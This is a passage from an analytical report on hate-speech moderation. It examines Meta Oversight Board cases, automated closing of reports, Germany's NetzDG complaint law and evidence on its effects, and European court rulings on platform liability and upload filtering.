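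TikTok defended its plans by saying that automated systems already made about 85% of its removals. Like a proactive rate, this figure does not measure accuracy, and it covers removals under all of TikTok's rules, not only those on hate speech. Software may make most removals by handling spam, nudity and copies of known videos, while people decide most of the difficult hate-speech cases in the other 15%. If so, a platform could moderate hate speech much less accurately after losing its reviewers, even if software already made nearly all its removals.

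## Five hate-speech decisions before Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board publishes detailed histories of a small number of posts, which often record who reported the post, whether a person reviewed it and what happened on appeal. These details can help explain how a particular mistake came about, which totals covering millions of posts cannot do. Meta pays for the Board, which The Standard's *Oversight Board blasts 'inadequate' Meta safeguards for AI deepfakes* (2026) calls "quasi-independent".

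Users can appeal to the Board if Meta removes their post, or if it leaves up a post they reported. The Board's ruling on a post is binding, and Meta must also consider whether it can apply the ruling to identical posts in a similar context. The Board's policy recommendations are not binding, though Meta has to respond to them within 60 days. The Board cannot hear every appeal. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026), it gives priority to cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's rules. (In the EU, users can also take a dispute to certified outside bodies.)

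### Three posts that stayed up

In September 2020, an Instagram user posted a meme in which the cartoon character Squidward presents "fun facts" about the Holocaust. The meme suggested that six million Jews could not have been murdered and that the chimneys at Auschwitz were built after the war. Users reported it six times for hate speech, according to the Oversight Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024). Software handled four of the reports, either finding no violation or closing the report. Two human reviewers handled the others, and both decided that the post broke no rule.

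The first of these reviews took place on 7 October 2020, five days before Meta explicitly banned Holocaust denial. Meta told the Board that it would not have removed the post under the earlier rules. The Board disagreed, because those rules already prohibited mocking the victims of hate crimes. The second review was in May 2023, and Meta accepts that the reviewer made a mistake. The reason is unknown, because Meta does not require reviewers to record why they leave a post up. The user who had reported the post appealed, and software closed the appeal without review.

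Meta removed the meme only after the Board took up the case, more than two and a half years after it was posted. The user claimed to be a comedian parodying the far right, but had insisted in the comments that the meme's content was "real history". In January 2024, the Board ruled that the post was Holocaust denial. A minority of its members thought Meta had not adequately justified its ban on Holocaust denial.

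The second post came from a Facebook user in Poland, whose biography read "I am a transphobe". In April 2023, the user posted a picture of curtains in the colours of the transgender flag, with Polish text about "curtains that hang themselves" and "spring cleaning". Eleven people filed 12 reports about it, according to the Oversight Board's *Post in Polish targeting trans people*. Meta's systems closed ten of the reports without human review. The other two, made under the rule on suicide and self-injury, went to reviewers, who found no violation. Three users appealed. One appeal reached a reviewer, who also left the post up, and software closed the other two.

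No human reviewer saw any report or appeal that described the post as hate speech, but Meta told the Board that its reviewers had applied the internal hate-speech guidelines strictly. Under those guidelines, an attack on a flag counts as an attack on a concept or institution, which is allowed. After the Board chose the case, Meta's specialists disagreed, reasoning that a concept cannot hang itself, so the joke had to be about transgender people and their suicide rate. Meta removed the post and disabled the account, which already had several violations. In January 2024, the Board ruled that the post broke Meta's rules on hate speech and on suicide. Sending the post to another ordinary reviewer would probably not have helped, because that reviewer would have had the same guidelines.

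The third post was a video from November 2025 in which an apparently AI-generated likeness of a Labour councillor in Scotland says that refugees are welcome even if they rape women, because white people do that too. The councillor and another user reported it as bullying and harassment. Meta's systems did not prioritise the post for human review after these reports or after both users appealed, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026). The other user then appealed to the Board.

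This time Meta's specialists thought the post should stay up. Meta explained in May 2026 that they took the video to be about the actions of some refugees, while the rule covers claims that all or most refugees are criminals. In September 2026 a majority of the Board ruled that the post was hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of serious crimes and predatory sexual behaviour. A minority thought the video targeted the politician's supposed views, and that political speech deserved a higher threshold for removal. The wording supports both readings, since the video mocks a politician by having her repeat an accusation against the people she defends. Meta said it would comply with the ruling within seven days.

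A reviewer who read the first report would probably have left the video up, since Meta's experts later did. The users had reported it as bullying, which made removal even less likely because Meta's bullying rule protects private individuals, but not adult public figures, from unwanted manipulated images.

| Post | Reports | Reports that led to human review | Appeals to Meta | Appeals that led to human review |
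|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holocaust-denial meme | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Polish post about trans people | 12 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Video of the Scottish councillor | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

People reviewed the posts after only four of the 20 reports and one of the six appeals. All five reviews left the post up, but this is weak evidence of how good Meta's reviewers are. If a reviewer had removed the post, the users who reported it would have had no reason to go to the Board. The Board also looks for cases that expose a wider problem, so its decisions are good evidence of how mistakes happen, but nobody can calculate an error rate from them.

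### How reports and appeals close automatically

When Meta lost much of its reviewing capacity in 2020, it introduced emergency measures that it called its COVID-19 automation policies. Under these policies, software closed some reports and appeals without review but kept open those that might be high-risk. The policies were still in force in May 2023, when software closed the appeal about the Holocaust meme. By then, the World Health Organization and the United States had both declared the public-health emergency over. The Board objected that a temporary measure had become permanent, and asked Meta to confirm publicly whether it had ended all the policies.

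In its *Holocaust Denial Post*, Meta explains that it had since changed the configuration of the automation but kept the old COVID-19 label, because changing the label would have been technically difficult. Meta acknowledged that its answers to the Board could have been clearer. Its reply is only partly reassuring, because changing the configuration does not mean that every appeal is reviewed, and other cases show that automatic closing continued.

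In one case, a user reported an explicit AI-generated image of a female public figure on Instagram. Nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so it closed automatically, and so did the appeal, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024). In September 2026, the Board ruled on a manipulated video that ridiculed a Muslim health campaigner. Meta had automatically closed the report and the appeal in that case too, the Hungarian news site Infostart reported.

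Meta also closes reports when a post ranks too low in its triage. It closed the first hate-speech report about the Polish post because software gave the post low scores for severity and virality. It then closed every later hate-speech report about the post on the basis of that first decision. Meta calls this practice deduplication, and it groups repeated reports of the same post to stop reviewers from making conflicting decisions. The Board accepted that this was reasonable on a large platform, but warned that it makes the first decision more important.

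Severity scores are least reliable for posts like this one. A classifier that fails to detect hate speech in a joke about curtains is unlikely to remove the post and likely to give it a low severity score, which keeps it from human reviewers who might understand it. The Board suggested Meta could have included the poster's biography in the score. It also thought Meta should always give priority to the most severe hate speech, but Meta can do this only if its software detects that speech first.

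Ranking posts by virality also does little to protect against attacks that few people see, as happened with the simulated review team for Twitter. The Holocaust meme had fewer than 500 views, and the Polish post had fewer than 50 reactions.

It is unusual for eleven people to report a post with so few reactions, and the Board listed the number of reports relative to the post's reach among the signs Meta had missed. Grouping the reports hides this sign unless the system also counts them. An organised campaign against a permitted post could produce the same pattern, so a high count would justify sending the post to a reviewer but not removing it automatically.

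### Reclaimed slurs

Two of the Board's cases concern the opposite error. Meta's rules allow people to use slurs about themselves or in an empowering way if their intent is clear. In November 2021, an Instagram account about queer life in Arabic culture posted pictures, each showing an Arabic word used to insult effeminate men. According to Meta (2022), the caption said that the user had been abused with one of the words and wanted to reclaim their power. Meta removed the post as hate speech. The Board overturned the removal in *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) because the post explained its purpose in Arabic and English, so the exception clearly applied.

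Meta made a similar mistake almost four years later. In September 2025, a Brazilian user posted nine images on Instagram honouring older lesbian couples, whom she called "grandmothers". Families and neighbours had often described such women as very close friends, even when they had lived together for decades. Two of the images included "sapatão", a Brazilian slur for lesbians, which the user said she and others were reclaiming. Meta removed a different image, which contained no slur.

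After the Board brought the appeal to Meta's attention, the company restored the image. Meta acknowledged that the image contained no slur and that the other images used the word in an explicitly positive way. The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* does not record whether software or a user flagged the image, or whether a person reviewed it before Meta removed it. The Board published the case in April 2026 as a summary decision, a short form it uses when Meta has already admitted its mistake.

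In a case from Argentina, a user posted a poem across eight images, criticising the government and urging readers to protest. Software flagged the second image, which contained slurs for gay men and trans women, and sent it to a reviewer. According to the Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Slurs Removal Shows Errors in Instagram Carousel Moderation*, the reviewer could not see the other seven images. Meta removed the flagged image and gave the user a strike, and a second reviewer rejected the appeal. Meta's experts later looked at all eight images and reversed the decision.

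Meta had a person review what the classifier flagged before removing it, but its review tool hid the context the reviewer needed. A reviewer who sees only two slurs on a picture has little more information than the software had. The tool may also have contributed to the Brazilian mistake, but that case is harder to explain because the image Meta removed would have looked harmless on its own. Something apparently linked it to the slurs in the other images without considering what those images meant.

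The Board has found the same error in other posts, about drag performance and Pride, and Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes a group of five more that the Board dealt with in June 2026. One was a clip from Greece in which a drag queen used a derogatory word for gay men to describe themselves. These repeated errors suggest a lasting weakness in how Meta applies the exception, although the Board has repeatedly focused on reclaimed slurs and may be more likely to choose such cases.

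### A cartoon in a matching bank

The Board's clearest example of one mistake spreading across a platform comes from a case outside the hate-speech rule. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon resembling the crest of the national police, with three officers who appeared to be kicking and beating someone. A reviewer's mistaken decision had put the cartoon in a Media Matching Service bank, a list Meta uses to find copies. Software then removed every match it found, including this user's post.

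In all, 215 users appealed, and 98% of them won. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board, according to Popular Science's *Facebook’s automated image removal system is flawed, says Oversight Board*. A successful appeal restored that user's post but didn't prevent Meta from removing the cartoon when someone else uploaded it. Many of those affected presumably never appealed. Users appealed roughly 3% of YouTube's video removals and 12.5% of Facebook's hate-speech removals in early 2020. If the rate for the cartoon was in that range, Meta removed it between about 1,700 and 7,200 times.

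Meta could have found the mistake from the first few appeals. Suppose that the cartoon really had broken the rules, and that reviewers wrongly restore 10% of such posts on appeal. If they decide independently, the probability that the first three appeals all succeed is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in 1,000. A system that suspended an entry after three successful appeals in a row, and asked a specialist to check it, would seldom suspend a correct one. It would have spared nearly all the later users in this case.

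In *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), the Oversight Board urged Meta to remove permitted images from its banks quickly and to limit how long a suspect image could remain there while Meta checked it. Meta replied that teams without a way to flag such images for another review were developing one. It was also in the early stages of testing a "hygiene sweep", which uses appeals to look for patterns in wrongful removals.

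Matching banks spread correct decisions as efficiently as wrong ones. After the Board took up the case of the AI-generated image on Instagram, Meta removed the image and added it to a bank.

### What Meta did with the recommendations

Most people who will ever see a post have probably seen it by the time the Board rules. The video of the Scottish councillor had been online for ten months. A ruling can therefore do little about the original harm, and the Board's wider influence depends on recommendations that Meta is free to reject.

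Several of these concern what Meta records about its decisions. When the Board asked how well Meta's systems removed Holocaust denial, the company had no data, because reviewers could label a post only as "hate speech", not as a particular kind. The Board recommended more detailed labels, including for wrongful removals. These labels could also provide better training material for classifiers and reviewers. Outside research for the Board had found fewer posts with obvious terms such as "Holohoax" since the 2020 ban, but users were still evading detection by replacing vowels with symbols or using cartoons. Without separate labels, Meta cannot tell whether its software is getting better at finding these disguised posts.

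The Board has also asked for changes to the automated systems. In February 2026, it overturned Meta's decisions to leave up two posts that used monkey emojis to demean Black people, according to the Board's *Multiple Case Decision* (2026). It recommended that Meta audit the training data for its automated hateful-conduct systems. After the two rulings on manipulated videos in September 2026, it asked Meta to use signs of AI manipulation when deciding which reports to review first, Infostart reported. Doing so might have brought the Scottish video to a reviewer sooner, though it would not have settled whether the video was hate speech.

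Meta has sometimes responded to a recommendation by saying that it already does what the Board wants. After the Argentine case, the Board asked for a process to ensure that reviewers' tools work with each new type of post. Meta replied that its existing risk reviews covered this, but it did not publish evidence of this or show the Board the details.

Meta has been even slower to respond on accuracy. In September 2024, the Board recommended that Meta publish its internal audits of how accurately people and software enforce the hate-speech rule, in a form that allows comparison between languages or regions. Meta agreed only to share worldwide accuracy data with the Board in confidence. It later postponed doing so, saying it needed time to finish switching from proactive detection to user reports. Meta had still not provided the data when the Board published its decision on the Brazilian post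 in April 2026.

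## Germany's NetzDG: removal after a complaint, under a deadline

Most of the user reports in the Oversight Board's cases were closed without anyone reading them. By contrast, from January 2018 Germany's Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz (Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG) required large platforms to check each complaint about a criminal post and, if the post was unlawful, to remove or block it by a deadline. The law did not require platforms to remove posts that no one had complained about.

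Before passing NetzDG, the government tried a voluntary agreement. More than a million refugees arrived in 2015 and 2016, and hate speech against them spread online. Heiko Maas, the justice minister, got Facebook, Google and Twitter to promise to remove most illegal content within 24 hours of a notification. Jugendschutz.net, an organisation that monitors compliance with youth-protection law, then tested each platform with about 200 items. *Germany’s NetzDG* (Echikson and Knodt, 2018) reports that YouTube removed 90%, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. Maas cited these results to justify a law. The first draft would also have required platforms to block re-uploads of the same illegal content, but lawmakers dropped this requirement after critics argued that it conflicted with EU law.

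### What the law required

The *Network Enforcement Act* (2017) required platforms to offer users an easy-to-find complaint procedure. After a complaint, a platform had 24 hours to remove or block "manifestly unlawful" content, unless it had agreed a longer period with the police or prosecutors. For other unlawful content, it generally had seven days. It could take longer if the decision depended on facts it still had to establish, and it could pass difficult cases to a self-regulatory body.

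The law applied to commercial social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. These at first included Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Twitter, and later TikTok and Reddit. According to the Council of Europe, the law did not cover messaging services, professional networks or gaming platforms.

NetzDG listed existing crimes, such as incitement to hatred, insult, defamation and the display of banned symbols like the swastika, and created no new speech offences. The list only partly overlapped with platforms' hate-speech rules. Insulting a neighbour can be a crime in Germany even if the insult has nothing to do with her religion, while a post that demeans a religious group can break Facebook's rules without amounting to incitement.

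A platform risked a fine of up to €50 million if it systematically failed to comply, but no penalty for a single honest mistake. The maximum fine was well above the $20.7 million a year that Tonneau and colleagues estimated it would cost to review German tweets. Only one fine had taken legal effect by September 2021, according to *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021). Facebook paid €5 million for a faulty compliance report, not for failing to remove particular posts.

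A 2021 amendment gave both the person who complained and the author of the post the right to have the platform reconsider its decision. Before then, the law gave authors no way to contest a wrongful removal with the platform. France adopted a similar law in 2020, and the EU's Digital Services Act replaced NetzDG in 2024.

### Why the complaint figures are hard to compare

Every six months, platforms had to publish reports on how they handled complaints. In the first half of 2018, Facebook removed or blocked 21.2% of the content that users complained about under the law, and Twitter 10.8%. Echikson and Knodt found that Google, which owns YouTube, and Twitter together rejected almost four-fifths of complaints.

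The numbers of complaints below for Twitter come from Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz's *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (2024). The numbers for the other two platforms come from The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024).

| Platform and period | Complaints | Removed or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, all of 2018 | almost 500,000 | at least 50,000 (about 10%) |
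| Facebook, January to June 2023 | 124,597 | about 16,300 (13.1%) |
| YouTube, January to June 2023 | 193,131 | about 30,900 (16.0%) |

Facebook was the most widely used social network in Germany, yet it received about a third fewer complaints than YouTube in 2023. Part of the reason is probably how each company accepted complaints. YouTube built the NetzDG option into its ordinary reporting menu, while Facebook set up a separate form. The Future of Free Speech (2023), a think tank at Vanderbilt University that campaigns for free expression, says the authorities fined Facebook because the form was too hard to find. This fits Andres and Slivko's account of a faulty report, since users who can't find the form report posts in the ordinary way, and the company's NetzDG report leaves those complaints out.

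Twitter also made reporting difficult. A user had to choose which paragraph of the criminal code a tweet violated, then sign a statement acknowledging that a false report would break Twitter's rules. Olga Slivko argued in ZEW's *Legislation Effective Against Hate Speech on the Internet* that this made reporting risky for the user.

Another weakness of the removal figures is that a removal after a NetzDG complaint does not necessarily mean that the platform found the post unlawful. Platforms typically checked a reported post against their own rules first and deleted it everywhere if it broke them. If it passed, they checked it against German criminal law and, if it broke that law, blocked it only in Germany. Echikson and Knodt add that companies preferred to rely on their own rules because this reduced their risk of liability under the NetzDG.

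In a hypothetical example, users report the same 1,000 posts on two platforms, and both platforms remove the same 150. The first counts every report as a NetzDG complaint and publishes a removal rate of 15%. The second counts only the 100 reports made through a legal form that only determined users find. Those reports lead to 25 removals, while the 900 made through the ordinary button lead to 125. The second platform therefore publishes 100 complaints and a removal rate of 25%, although it made the same decisions as the first.

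### The incentive to remove too much

Critics of NetzDG argued that it would lead platforms to remove lawful speech. The law threatened a fine for leaving unlawful posts up, but had no penalty for removing lawful ones. In terms of the costs used earlier for deciding when to review a post, it raised C_fn, the cost to the platform of leaving up a post it should remove, without raising C_fp, the cost of a wrongful removal. If nobody reviews the post, removal is cheaper for the platform when

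probability that the post is unlawful > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If removing a lawful post and leaving up an unlawful one are equally bad for a platform, it should remove posts that are more likely than not to be unlawful. If the risk of a fine makes leaving up an unlawful post nine times as bad as removing a lawful one, the threshold for removal falls to a 10% chance that the post is unlawful, and the platform will remove posts that have nearly a 90% chance of being lawful. Careful review would avoid many of these mistakes, but it takes time, and a deadline makes it more expensive. Alkiviadou (2025), in *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?*, argues that tight deadlines, unclear law and reliance on AI together lead to over-removal.

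The law did give platforms a reason to remove lawful posts, but the argument probably overstates how strong it was. Because the law punished only systematic failure, leaving up one more unlawful post added almost nothing to the expected fine. Removing lawful posts can also hurt a platform, since users may complain or leave. A platform could also protect itself by running an orderly complaints procedure, even if it rejected most complaints.

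The large platforms' complaint reports show that they rejected 80% to 90% of complaints, which suggests that they were not removing every doubtful post to be safe. Echikson and Knodt concluded that the law had not forced platforms into a "take down, ask later" approach.

Low removal rates do not rule out over-removal, because many complaints may have been unfounded. Suppose that only 50 of 1,000 complaints concern unlawful posts and that a platform removes 131 posts, the rate Facebook reported in 2023. Even if it removes all 50 unlawful posts, the other 81 posts, or 62% of those removed, are lawful. Removal rates also depend heavily on who complains. In an EU monitoring exercise shortly before NetzDG's penalties took effect, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube removed all of the roughly 200 items that two accredited German organisations had reported. The platforms may have removed them without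 much thought, or the organisations may have had enough experience to choose clear cases.

### Deleted comments in three countries

The Future of Free Speech's 2024 study tried to measure over-removal by examining comments that disappeared. Its researchers chose 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels run by media outlets, politicians and parties, 20 each in France, Germany and Sweden. For two weeks per country in June and July 2023, they downloaded the comments on recent posts every eight or ten minutes and recorded which ones disappeared. Of 1,276,731 comments, 43,497 (3.4%) disappeared. Legal experts judged a random sample of 1,000 deleted comments for each platform in France and Germany, and all the deleted comments in Sweden, where there were just over 800 per platform.

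| | Comments deleted, Facebook | Comments deleted, YouTube | Lawful share of deleted comments, Facebook | Lawful share of deleted comments, YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.58% | 11.46% | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| France | 1.19% | 7.23% | 92.1% | 87.5% |
| Sweden | 0.46% | 4.07% | 94.6% | 94.6% |

More than half of the deleted comments in every sample were ordinary opinions that attacked no one. Germany had the highest share of deleted comments that were lawful. The researchers suggested that NetzDG could explain this, because platforms there may have removed too much for fear of fines.

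The study cannot show this because it could not determine who deleted a comment. The commenter may have removed it after noticing a typo, the page's owner may have disliked it, or the platform may have enforced its own rules. Those rules forbid much lawful speech, including spam, which made up 29.5% of the deleted comments on the Swedish Facebook pages. Some deleted comments were hate speech that national law permits but platform rules forbid.

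The comparison between countries gives the theory only partial support. German YouTube channels lost the largest share of comments, but they included Deutsche Welle, which has an international audience and often publishes in English. On Facebook, German pages lost about half the share of comments that French pages did, and only slightly more than Swedish pages, although neither France nor Sweden had NetzDG. In Denmark, which also had no such law, an earlier study using similar methods found that 6.2% of comments on media outlets' Facebook pages disappeared and that only 1.1% of those were illegal.

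The think tank also concluded that over-removal of lawful content may be a bigger problem than under-removal of illegal content. Its legal experts did not examine the comments that stayed up, so they could not measure under-removal. Their sample implies that about 250 of the 23,070 deleted comments on the German YouTube channels were illegal. If one in 500 of the 178,279 remaining comments was illegal, about 360 illegal comments stayed up, more than were removed. The experts may also have missed some illegal comments, because they could not see the comments that replies were answering.

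### Whether hateful tweets declined

Andres and Slivko studied whether the law made tweets less hateful. They collected more than 160,000 tweets about migration and religion, posted between July 2016 and June 2019. The authors were 602 followers of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) who lived in Germany, and 735 followers of Austria's far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ) who lived elsewhere, mostly in Austria. Perspective API, the scoring software that Tonneau and colleagues also tested, rated each tweet. The method, called difference-in-differences, uses the second group to estimate what would have happened without the law:

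effect of the law = change among users in Germany − change among users elsewhere

After statistical adjustments, the score for attacks on people's identity fell by 2.6 points (about 5%) relative to the comparison group, from an average of 57 out of 100. The score for severe toxicity fell by about 6%, while the score for threats did not clearly change. The number of hateful tweets fell by 11%, or about one tweet per user every three months.

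The result depends on the assumption that the two groups would have changed in the same way without NetzDG. The unadjusted average identity-attack score fell from 59.9 to 57.4 in Germany but rose from 52.8 to 58.6 in the comparison group, so most of the unadjusted difference comes from the increase outside Germany. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2018. But the FPÖ joined Austria's government in December 2017, weeks before NetzDG's penalties took effect, and this could have changed how the party's followers wrote about migrants.

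Jiménez Durán and colleagues compared different kinds of users before and after the law, instead of using Austria as a comparison. They collected 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 containing the German word for refugee. Among the quarter of users whose earlier tweets were the most toxic, toxicity fell by 19% relative to other users. Among AfD followers, it fell by about 5%.

The 19% figure is probably too high, because people selected for unusual hostility in one period tend to be less hostile in the next, even if nothing else changes. The sudden drop when the law begins does not rule this out, because the researchers classified users by their tweets up to that point. The result for AfD followers does not have this problem, since following a party is not a measure of past toxicity. That result also agrees well with Andres and Slivko's estimate.

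Both studies used tweets that were still online when the researchers collected them, so average hatefulness could have fallen because people wrote less hatefully or because Twitter had deleted the worst tweets. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found no sign that hostile users were posting less, since those users posted more tweets about refugees. The platforms subject to NetzDG also gained about 8% more users in Germany than would be expected from trends in other countries and on Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia. This is some evidence against widespread silencing, but it cannot show how many lawful tweets Twitter removed.

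*New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate* reports that civil-society organisations working against online hate saw little effect from NetzDG on how common or visible it was, and argues that a law that relies on complaints will often miss it. This is consistent with the two Twitter studies, because few people would notice a 5% fall in average toxicity. Tonneau and colleagues also found that most hateful tweets in German stayed up while the law was in force.

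### Attacks on refugees

Jiménez Durán and colleagues also examined whether the law reduced violence. They used records of 10,080 anti-refugee incidents, most of them damage to refugees' homes, and compared German municipalities with more and fewer AfD followers on Facebook. If online hate contributes to attacks, a law that reduces online hate should reduce attacks most where many people had been seeing it.

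The researchers report that attacks fell by 1% for each standard deviation (a measure of the typical difference between municipalities) in AfD followers per head. This may understate the fall, because they analysed a transformed count of attacks, and changes in that count do not translate directly into percentages when most municipalities have no attacks in a given quarter. The estimated fall was 0.009 on a scale that averaged 0.12, which is closer to 8%.

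This comparison assumes that, without the law, attacks would have followed the same trend in both kinds of municipality. Trends before the law were similar, and the result held when the researchers accounted for AfD votes, the number of refugees and general Facebook use. The timing is less clear, because they count the law's effect from October 2017, three months before platforms could be fined and just after an election in which the AfD entered parliament for the first time. Platforms may have prepared early, but the researchers did not directly measure what Facebook removed, and their evidence of milder language comes from Twitter.

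In a separate test, the researchers compared Germany with a weighted combination of 21 other countries and estimated that the law prevented about 250 hate crimes a year. This comparison does not rely on differences between German municipalities, but it assumes that nothing else made Germany diverge from those countries after 2017.

The law does not seem to have changed people's opinions of refugees, according to survey data. Its estimated effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one, so the researchers think it made attacks harder to organise. But they could identify the number of attackers in only 9% of incidents, so the evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence that attacks declined.

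## Whether the law may require filtering before anyone complains

NetzDG required platforms to act only after someone complained. A stricter law could make a website liable for hate speech that nobody had reported, and the website could then protect itself only by searching for such posts. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this kind of liability in *Delfi AS v. Estonia* (2015). The Court, which is not part of the EU, hears complaints that a country has violated the European Convention on Human Rights.

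### Twenty comments about a ferry company

In January 2006 Delfi, a large Estonian news portal, published an article about a ferry company that had damaged the ice roads people use to drive to the islands in winter. Readers posted 185 comments within a couple of days. About 20 of them threatened or grossly insulted L., the company's main shareholder, according to Fieldfisher's *Delfi v Estonia increased risk of liability for online news portals*. One told him to burn in his own ship and called him a "sick Jew". Most of the other abusive comments did not mention religion or ethnicity, so the Court used "hate speech" more broadly than platforms usually do.

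Delfi received about 10,000 comments a day and published them without checking them first. Its software deleted comments that contained certain stems of obscene words. Any reader could also flag a comment as insulting or hateful, and Delfi would quickly remove it. Neither safeguard removed the comments in this case, which stayed up for six weeks until L.'s lawyers complained. Delfi took them down the same day, but the Estonian courts held the company liable and awarded L. €320.

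In *Case of Delfi AS v. Estonia* (2015), Delfi argued before the European Court of Human Rights that it should be liable only for ignoring a complaint. Fifteen of the 17 judges rejected this. They accepted that removing comments after notice is adequate in many cases, but ruled that a country may hold a large commercial portal liable for failing to remove clearly unlawful hate speech or threats of violence without delay, even if nobody has complained.

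Several facts counted against Delfi. It invited comments, earned money from them, and had the sole power to edit or remove them (Kuczerawy and Ombelet, 2015, *Not so different after all*). L. had no realistic way to pursue the anonymous commenters, and the award was small. Out-Law News reported that the judges also thought a large portal could prevent or quickly remove hate speech more easily than a victim could continuously monitor the internet for it.

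The majority denied that such a duty amounted to "private censorship", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The two dissenting judges, András Sajó and Nona Tsotsoria, thought it would lead to private censorship. They argued that a company that must remove comments it does not know about has to monitor comments around the clock, which is in practice no different from a blanket prior restraint (a requirement to get approval before publishing). A company also has little reason to defend a stranger's comment if it could be liable for it, so it will delete too much or stop accepting comments.

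The dissenters were right about the judgment's practical effect. The majority required Delfi to remove only clearly unlawful comments, but someone has to read each comment, or have software score it, to find out whether it is clearly unlawful. A portal therefore has fewer comments to delete but must still check all of them. Reading 10,000 comments a day at 30 seconds each would take about 83 hours, or about ten people working full shifts. Delfi later started checking all comments before publishing them.

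A large news portal might be able to do this without software, but Facebook could not. According to the Council of Europe's *Commercially run internet news portal was liable for offensive online comments*, however, the case did not concern discussion forums or social media platforms, so the ruling did not cover Facebook. The judges also decided only that Estonia was allowed to impose this liability, not that other countries had to.

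### Vulgar comments and a politician's Facebook wall

Eight months later, the Court reached the opposite result in *MTE v. Hungary* (2016). Hungarian courts had held a news portal and an association of internet companies liable for comments accusing two property websites of cheating their customers. The comments were vulgar but contained no hate speech or threats. Nobody had asked for their removal before the lawsuit, and both defendants deleted them when they learned of it. The Court found that holding the defendants liable violated freedom of expression because it required "excessive and impracticable forethought".

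The two rulings are compatible, since the comments in one were clearly unlawful and those in the other were not. But this difference is less helpful to a website deciding what to check, because both kinds of comment arrive together and the website has to look at a comment to tell which kind it is.

In *Sanchez v. France* (2023), the Court extended the reasoning to an individual user of a social network. Julien Sanchez, a far-right candidate for the French parliament, posted about a political rival on his public Facebook wall in 2011. Two other people replied with hateful comments about Muslims. One deleted his comment within a day. Sanchez asked his followers to be careful what they wrote but left the remaining comments up. The French courts fined him €3,000 for incitement to hatred. The Court upheld the conviction by 13 votes to 4.

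The judges in Sanchez's case thought that some moderation after posting, or automatic filtering, would be desirable to find clearly unlawful comments even if no victim had complained. This is more favourable to filtering than *MTE*. But Sanchez had only a few comments to read on a wall that he had chosen to make public during an election campaign, and he knew that the discussion had turned nasty. His case therefore does not show that a country may require Facebook to score every post.

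### Copies and new posts under EU law

EU law sets a clearer limit. Since 2000, it has forbidden member states to impose on hosting services a general obligation to monitor what users store or actively look for illegal activity. The Digital Services Act now contains the same ban. A host is normally liable only if it knows about illegal content and fails to remove it. Estonia's courts avoided these rules by treating Delfi as an active publisher of the comments rather than a neutral host.

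The EU's Court of Justice applied the ban to a social network in *SABAM v. Netlog* (2012). A Belgian music-rights society wanted the network to install a filter that would check all users' files for copyright infringement, at the network's expense and with no time limit. The judges ruled that no national court could order such a filter.

The ban still allows narrower orders. In 2016 a Facebook user shared an article about the Austrian Greens' policy on refugees and called Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, who led the party's group in parliament, a "lousy traitor", a "corrupt oaf" and a member of a "fascist party". The Austrian courts found the post unlawful and asked the Court of Justice how far an order against Facebook could reach. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019), the Court ruled that a court may order a platform to remove identical posts, whoever publishes them. It may also order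 the removal of equivalent posts, whose message is essentially unchanged, if the platform does not have to make an "independent assessment" of them.

This condition suits software that looks for copies. Once a court has decided that a particular statement is unlawful, the software only needs to find that statement again. No court has ruled on a new post about a different politician, so the software would have to determine whether it is unlawful. A classifier that estimates whether a post is hateful is making the independent assessment that the Court of Justice said a platform need not make.

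In practice, the condition works well for a copied image or an unaltered text, but badly for quotation. Suppose a journalist writes, "A man called her a corrupt oaf, and a court has ruled against him." The insult is word for word the same, but the message is different. Software that matches only the words will remove the journalist's post, while software that can tell the two apart has to assess what the post means.

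In 2022 the Court of Justice rejected Poland's challenge to an EU copyright law that in effect makes large platforms filter uploads. But it said that a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would violate freedom of expression. A copyright filter can at least compare an upload with a file from the owner, while a hate-speech classifier has no such file for a new post. In Tonneau and colleagues' test, most of the tweets that hate-speech classifiers ranked highest were permitted.

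### France's one-day deadline

A law can also put too much pressure on a platform after a complaint. France's 2020 Avia law gave platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly unlawful hate speech that a user had reported. A platform risked a fine of €250,000 for each failure. For terrorist content and child sexual abuse material, the police could demand removal within an hour.

France's Constitutional Council struck down these duties on 18 June 2020, before they took effect. It objected that no judge would be involved and that the 24-hour duty covered many offences. Some of these were difficult to assess in a day, especially if a platform received many reports at once. Because platforms could be punished for every failure, including the first, the Council thought they would remove whatever users reported, whether or not it was manifestly unlawful.

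Germany's law, by contrast, punished only systematic failure. The Council's objections apply more strongly to compulsory filtering, because a platform that has to find unlawful posts itself must make the same difficult legal decisions about far more posts, without a user's explanation of what is wrong with them.

### The objection that better software cannot answer

In *No amount of "AI" in content moderation will solve filtering's prior-restraint problem*, Emma Llansó (2020), then at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group, compared filters with the old licensing systems under which an author needed an official's permission to print. Her argument differs from most criticism of automated removal, which is about mistakes that better software could reduce. Human-rights law is especially strict about censorship before publication. The American Convention on Human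 Rights forbids it almost entirely, while the European Court of Human Rights permits it but examines it with particular care.

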